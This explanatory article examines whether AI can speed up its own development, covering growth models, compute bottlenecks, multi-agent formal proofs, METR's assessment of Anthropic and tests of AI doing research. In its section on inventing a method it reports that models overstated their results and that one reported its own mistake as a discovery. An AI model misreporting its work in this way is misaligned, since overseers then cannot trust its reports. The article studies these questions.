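The growth rate is then *L*^*a* / *S*^*b*. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *L* grows in proportion to *S*, so the growth rate varies as *S*^(*a* − *b*). Progress therefore accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*, which means that *r* = *a*/*b* is more than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

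If *b* is 1 and *r* is 1.2, the growth rate varies as *S*^0.2, so doubling *S* makes growth 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as fast. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. With the same *b* and an *r* of 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| Improvement in efficiency | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
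| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 6.7 months | 5 months | 3.9 months |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 20 months | 10 months | 5.8 months |
| 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 8.4 years | 20 months | 7.2 months |

Even if progress eventually slows, it is fast at first. Forethought estimated in 2025 that efficiency was doubling about every six months. At that pace, a 32-fold improvement takes two and a half years.

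The exact speeds depend on *a* and *b* separately. If *b* is 1, an *r* of 1.2 means that doubling the labor more than doubles the pace of research, which is optimistic because researchers get in each other's way. If *a* is 1 instead, the same *r* means that each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before.

With *r* at 1.2, any number of doublings would take less than eight months in total, so efficiency would become infinite. That is impossible, because a given set of chips can do only so much, and *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Forethought expects it to be well beyond the first AI that can replace researchers, partly because training that AI will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood.

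Ord studies such growth in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and doubts that anyone in the field expects it to actually become infinite. Such a model can still be useful if it fits the facts over a wide range before it breaks down. Ord also points out that most of these models treat better software as a way to run more copies of an AI. They leave out that the AI could also become more intelligent, so they may understate what is possible.

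### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers can estimate *r* without waiting for AI to take over, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI's researchers did this for several fields, using the number of researchers as the measure of effort. Forethought reports their central estimates:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
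| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to today's AI. Its estimate of *r* for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data don't rule out progress slowing down. The estimate is also for training efficiency, whereas the number of copies a company can run depends on how efficiently the model runs. An early internal analysis at Epoch AI suggested that *r* was at least as high for language models.

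Forethought then adjusts these figures. Companies can combine better training methods with better scaffolding and faster ways of running models, which might double *r*. New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But chips also became better and more numerous during the years these data cover, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. For a fixed number of chips, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2. The adjustments are rough, and the final range includes both a rapid acceleration and a clear slowdown.

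The newest estimate is close to the dividing line. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count both staff and compute for experiments as part of research effort. They assume that software efficiency, staff and experiment compute each triple every year. Efficiency then doubles as often as effort, so *r* is 1.

That result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. One study they cite finds that pretraining efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, which would make *r* about 0.8. Another finds a tenfold yearly improvement when it includes everything developers do to a model, which would make *r* about 2.1. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

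### Is the feedback strong enough today?

An *r* above 1 is enough only if AI does all the research. AI now does part of it, so doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much a better model adds to research. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the company stopped adding people and chips.

The economists measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so to keep the same pace, those 4.5 points have to roughly double what the company's researchers and AI achieve together, a gain of about 15% per point. From engineers' reports of their own productivity, the economists estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding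 agents appeared. At 9%, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the next doubling then takes a third longer, unless the company adds people or chips.

They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. But this conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is 2.1 instead of 1, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the present 9% is already enough. If *r* is 0.8, the required gain rises to more than 18%. The 9% figure is also based on people's estimates of their own speed, which may be too high.

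The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) writes that the feedback would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". Naam's chart of the feedback's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures imply that it has to become only 1.7 times as strong.

Another method in the same paper can produce a gap as large as Naam's. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, each input's effect on research should match its share of the budget. Older estimates imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. Companies don't publish how much of their research budget goes to running AI. If it were a tenth, each point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, which is 5 to 10 times too little. If it were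 half, each point would add 7.5% to 15%, which might just be enough. Such a calculation can go out of date within months when a company increases its use of AI as fast as OpenAI has.

Naam's case doesn't depend only on that number. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the rest of it:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research.
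- Each further gain in AI's abilities should speed up research by less than the last.
- Faster progress will require exponentially more money and compute.
- There is no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

The point about acceleration came into doubt first, when METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up. The point about short pieces of research describes the present, and AI could take over longer ones. The other two objections are more lasting, but they don't rule out an explosion by themselves. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to outweigh the growth in AI labor. In Forethought's example, progress accelerates even though each doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before.

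According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth model, this means that *b* is greater than zero. That doesn't rule out an explosion, which requires only that *b* be smaller than *a*.

Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too. Two of the nine economists behind the 15% figure also wrote, in a July note for METR (2026), that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

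Progress could also accelerate briefly and then stall. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a model's training, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. Total compute falls by only about half, for the same reason that Amdahl's law limits a partly automated project. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of what its chips can do, using them better can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking the result takes little compute, as when it makes a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of compute to test.

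### Experiments need chips

Testing a new design usually means training a model with it, which takes chips, and even a million AI programmers couldn't make more chips by writing code. Experiments already use most of the compute that goes into research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but the company had no more chips, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

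Forethought gives several reasons why they might not have to:

- More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- With so much labor available, a company could check every experiment for bugs, choose the most promising ones and stop each as soon as the answer was clear.
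- Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, take little compute to test.

However, small experiments may not reveal the value of some of the best improvements. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite finds that pretraining has become 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Forethought also worries that researchers have been collecting the easy improvements at each new scale of computing and couldn't keep doing so if the scale stopped growing.

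Economists describe this problem by asking how easily one input can replace another. If clever planning can make up for missing experiments, labor and compute are substitutes. If every idea needs a large test however clever its inventor is, they are complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort:

*F* = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

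Here *K* is research compute, *L* is labor, and *γ* is the weight of compute. The number *σ*, called the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. At exactly 1 the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*). If the two inputs have equal weight and labor grows a millionfold while compute stays fixed, research effort grows as follows:

| *σ* | Growth in research effort |
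|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 2-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | About 250,000-fold |

The condition for explosive progress therefore depends on *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, *r* only has to exceed 1. If *σ* is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, *r* has to exceed 2. If *σ* is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress can explode only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. If they did get easier, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

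They estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. These companies did, and the estimate of *σ* was 2.58, high enough for an explosion.

But training runs also became much larger, and companies may need larger experiments to learn about their next models. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of experiments near the size of a leading model. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper, and companies kept paying for them. The estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra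 researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

Both estimates use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, so they disagree because they count different things as inputs, and the data can't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly a third of training compute, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies choose that number. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The first estimate has better data but assumes that a growing company never needs larger experiments.

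The answer may also change as AI improves. If AI became better than people at using tests on small models to predict how large ones will behave, a company would need fewer large experiments, and a shortage of chips would slow its research less. Data from before 2025 can't show whether this will happen, because AI did very little of the research then.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their research managers how much faster research would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, compute is the bottleneck. A better but more expensive test would be to randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets.

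In practice, the number of chips won't stay fixed. Individual AI companies are already using the money they earn from better AI to buy more chips. But building a data center takes much longer than changing a program, and society as a whole still has limited chips and power. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects friction and repeated work to increase as companies add agents and compute, keeping progress closer to linear.

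### Waiting for a model to train

Training also delays the feedback, since a leading model can take months to train from scratch. If each generation took three months, there could be at most four a year, however fast the AI researchers worked.

Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a training run takes two months, and researchers then make training 30 times as efficient. The company could cut the next run to about three weeks and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model better. It would have good reason to, since a model that trained for months would be out of date when it was finished. The company could also improve existing models through scaffolding or brief extra training. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, although it accepts that these methods might all fail.

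Ord shows that progress can't approach infinity within a finite time unless the time needed to go from one AI to its successor shrinks toward zero. At some point that time can't shrink any further, if only because chips need some time to run any test, and the most explosive phase would then end. But progress could still be extremely fast. Four generations in a year, each ten times as capable as the last by some measure, would bring a 10,000-fold improvement.

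### What ordinary jobs can show

Patel doesn't think AI's limits in other work show much about whether it will soon transform AI research, where programs can check many of the results. A reader who uses AI at work every day told him that they don't see it transforming work now ("this is not what I am seeing at all"), and Patel largely agrees. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and has argued for a year and a half that its inability to learn on the job holds back productivity.

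Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities supports him on this. The feedback depends only on abilities that help improve software, so research could accelerate while little changed in most offices.

Even if AI can improve its own training data, as Patel expects, it will still need chips, because the only sure way to tell whether new data are better is to train a model on them. Patel's study with Jerry Han probably used tens of thousands of dollars of chip time, perhaps as much as $100,000.

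### If there is no explosion

The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, takes no side on whether an intelligence explosion will happen and has come to think it is the wrong thing to argue about. Smith argues in the preface to the essay that AI is already better than people in many respects and will probably soon be much better in most or all of them. Smith writes that the "AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" whether or not an explosion happens in 2027.

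The growth model partly supports Smith. With *r* at 0.8, progress slows from the start, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in 20 months if the first doubling takes one month. A rough estimate of *r* may therefore be enough if the only question is whether AI will ever far surpass people. But this calculation assumes that AI can do all the research, and Smith's forecast for 2040 assumes that progress will stay rapid for another 14 years.

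The speed of progress matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for it. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips, but Forethought points out that this would not detect a sudden improvement in software that runs on chips a company already has. Faster progress would also widen the gap between the leading company and a rival a few months behind. Ord adds that larger jumps between models could leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive.

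## What AI programmers have done so far, alone and in teams

The growth models can't settle whether AI will speed up its own development, but by late 2026 there was some direct evidence. Teams of agents had finished several very large projects in mathematics and programming. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how much faster the company was improving its models, and how much of that was due to AI. Other researchers had asked agents to do AI research by themselves, and the agents did much worse.

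### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Writing such a proof in Lean takes far more work, because the writer must include every small step that a human reader would fill in. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard holds a five-year grant to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

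In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents completed the formal proof in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, nearly all of which the final proof uses. Anthropic acknowledges that several earlier attempts failed. In those attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively.

The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform for organizing proofs. Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, built it with colleagues at Columbia University, and DAPLab (2026), a research group there, describes its main idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used it like this:

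1. An agent that couldn't prove a statement directly split it into smaller statements, and the platform recorded how they were connected.
2. Other agents asked the platform which unproved statements were ready to work on.
3. Each statement had its own files, so many agents could work at once without editing the same text.
4. A plain-language description of every statement helped agents find results they could reuse.

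This avoids most of the communication that slows down large human teams. An agent that needs a theorem has to read only its statement, because Lean has already checked the proof. A thousand agents can therefore rely on each other's work without discussing it.

People did very little of the mathematics. Peng occasionally told the agents what to do next, such as to get a particular theorem "done soon". But the agents were following a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof, so they didn't have to find the main ideas. Lean checked every step, and another program confirmed that the final statement was Fermat's. Buzzard said the result shows a lot about what computers can now check, but nothing new about mathematics.

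### One lead and 999 helpers

Anthropic later repeated the job with a thousand agents, no Prove2Me and no human directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin 2026) reports that a lead agent was told to split up the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The helpers claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and a program graded each finished proof. Every agent had its own virtual computer with no internet access. In earlier attempts about 100 agents had shared one machine, which ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that more than half of those runs had to stop or restart.

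The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first one. It wrote a third as much text, and its proof was a seventh as long.

These results are weaker evidence for the benefits of adding agents than they seem. The first team wrote about 6 billion fragments of text in 11 days, or 23 million an hour. The second wrote about 2 billion in 28.7 hours, or 70 million an hour. So at least ten times as many agents wrote only three times as much per hour. The second team also finished sooner because it needed less text. Many of its agents may have spent their time waiting for results they depended on, or for Lean to check their work.

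The second team also used a newer model, and people gave it the definitions it needed, a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. Because so many things changed at once, the experiment can't show how much the extra agents contributed.

It does show that large teams are affordable. At the list price of $40 per million fragments, the text the agents wrote cost about $80,000, not counting the text they read. A million agents working at the same rate would cost about $24 billion a year, less than half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

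### Finite groups and a program called Bun

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to write the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

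People contributed more to this project than to the work on Fermat. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the plan that the staff gave the agents at the start. But the published proof was also a less reliable guide. Axiom found 34 places where the project had to depart significantly from the literature. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true although its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The project had to prove the theorem another way, so the work was more than copying. Nine days later Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

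Agents have done similar things with ordinary software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Moving its roughly 535,000 lines of code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic, which owns Bun, has an interest in such stories. Still, a move like this is easier to check than most software projects, because anyone can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. Such tests are weaker than Lean, since they find errors only in the cases they cover.

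In all of these projects, people knew from the start what the finished work had to do. The work also split into many parts, most of which a computer could check quickly. Some work at an AI company, such as rewriting training software to run faster, is like that, but deciding what to try next is not.

### When several agents beat one

A large project that succeeds with many agents doesn't show whether fewer would have done as well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, December 2025) tested this by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on financial analysis, web research, planning in a video game and office tasks. Every arrangement had the same computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more.

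The results depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. In the video game, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse, because messages between agents used up some of the budget and left less for planning. Teams also tended to help little, or do harm, on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

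Agents that worked separately also multiplied errors about 17-fold compared with one agent, but a coordinator that checked their work limited this to about fourfold. The Fermat project fits this pattern, because Lean stopped any false result before another agent could use it.

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90% on an internal test of web research. But systems of this kind used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and on a related test the amount of text used explained most of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more compute rather than from cooperation.

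These experiments used models that are now at least a year old. Newer models may cooperate better, but they hadn't overcome the problem by August 2026. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when they must work together as lasting colleagues with their own goals and no clear boss. A research group is usually closer to the second situation.

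### What METR found at Anthropic

Large projects show what agents can build, but the argument for rapid self-improvement also requires them to speed up AI research. The best evidence on this is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not try out the unreleased models themselves. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that donations pay for METR's work.

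Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how task difficulty varies. Other assumptions about difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

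METR didn't determine why the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, but it offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind that AI companies can most easily train and test models on.

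This acceleration was easy to miss from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could be read as showing one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress can speed up for many reasons besides AI. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures but attributed it to reasoning models, which people had invented. The arrival of reasoning models can't fully explain METR's result, because the first ones appeared during the earlier period that METR used for comparison, but later improvements to them could have contributed.

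METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. The interviews were inconclusive. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

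The 80% figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in AI methods and details about bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

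According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence for this important claim is redacted, and for that part readers have to trust the people who saw it.

There are some reasons to trust them. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and was open about problems. For example, it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, that a colleague had reviewed that person's work, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. Even so, the 80% is an informed guess, and the AI Futures Project's shorter timelines depend heavily on it.

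METR also found that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". In October 2026, AI was mainly helping people do research faster.

### What the companies report about their own speed

Anthropic's estimates have risen during 2026, but they measure different things. In June the company reported that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

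Kwa (2026) argued that standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. The argument assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful. For example, one of Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem was seven times as long as the other.

By August Anthropic was saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the top of its tests. The confidential version of Anthropic's report was less definite, with a main estimate just below 2 and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that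 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's policy sets warning thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models available in July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In September, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as its best pace before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause.

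Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's employees reported in October came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold speed-up would require AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour. In April, Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

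Anthropic's more formal surveys have also had problems. METR (2026) criticized one from February for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect, although they aren't directly comparable. Agents in its research teams do about three days of work for every day of human work, but Tadepalli calculates that overall progress is only about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without the newest models.

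### Inventing a method

Agents still do badly at choosing research priorities and having new ideas. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to find a better way to train AI. People had recently invented such a method, which the first two models tested hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

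AI does much better at improving something that already works. Tom's Hardware reports on a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training software run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A model can do well on that test by making many small improvements and timing each one immediately. A measurable goal is evidently not enough for models to do well. Epoch AI's test also had one, and the models could run experiments, but they needed a good new idea.

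Epoch AI's test is harsh in one way, because it judged the models against a training method that worked, and people try many that don't. A human researcher who started from the same place with the same budget might well have failed too. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the method, so nobody can tell how much of it they could have invented.

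Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They chose two questions from unpublished research, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the finished research and rejected both projects.

Two projects are a small sample, and leading AI conferences reject roughly three quarters of submissions. A reviewer who has worked on the same question may also be especially hard to please. But the failure is consistent with Epoch AI's office test, where GPT-6 Astra reported its own mistake as a discovery. A company with a million such researchers would need a way to find the few good results among a huge number of confident reports.

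### More code, not many more releases

A similar gap appears in ordinary software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match, so the extra code produced little that people wanted to use.

Amdahl's law offers a simple explanation. If coding makes up about 36% of the total work, doing it 2.8 times as fast raises releases by 30%, provided the rest of the work takes as long as before. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about. This is only a rough illustration, because the 180% increase is the highest figure and some of the extra code may have been useless.

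Fast coding can also create work. *My picture of the present in AI* describes AI-written code that nobody properly understands, including the AI that wrote it. It adds that this matters less in much of AI research, where experiments are often small and separate. A company can throw away an experiment's code once it has the result, while a product's code has to keep working for years. The gap between coding speed and results may therefore be smaller in AI research than in commercial software.

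### How the premises hold up

The argument that many AI programmers could produce superhuman AI starts with AI that can program and do AI research as well as skilled people. AI already nearly matches them at programming when somebody can say exactly what the program should do, but it doesn't match them at research. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are small and used models that companies have since replaced, but METR reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic with much better access.

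The premise that companies can run a great many copies is probably true. A thousand agents have worked on one problem for a day, and the cost of their text suggests that a large company could afford a million. Finding enough useful work for them is harder. The Fermat agents had a list of milestones and thousands of statements to prove, but a research team has to come up with its own list.

There is good evidence that more copies get more done when a job splits into parts and a computer can check each one. For other jobs the evidence is mixed, and the controlled experiments found that teams can do much worse than a single agent. AI research includes both kinds of work. A company could give thousands of agents different experiments to program, but each new training method depends on the results of the last experiments, much as the steps in the video game depend on earlier ones.

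METR's assessment is the strongest support for the premise that this work makes AI better. It is consistent with AI's failures at independent research, because people can choose the ideas while AI tests them much faster. If that is what happened, progress could stop accelerating once researchers run out of good ideas or the chips to test them. It would speed up again if AI learned to supply the ideas too. Epoch AI could test whether AI can do this by repeating its experiment with a method invented after the newest models finished training.

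None of this evidence shows that improvements would extend to all cognitive work. The proofs and software projects were well defined. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, and even there it considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. If automated researchers trained a model that did much better at running a café without having practiced that kind of work, that would be evidence for the last premise.
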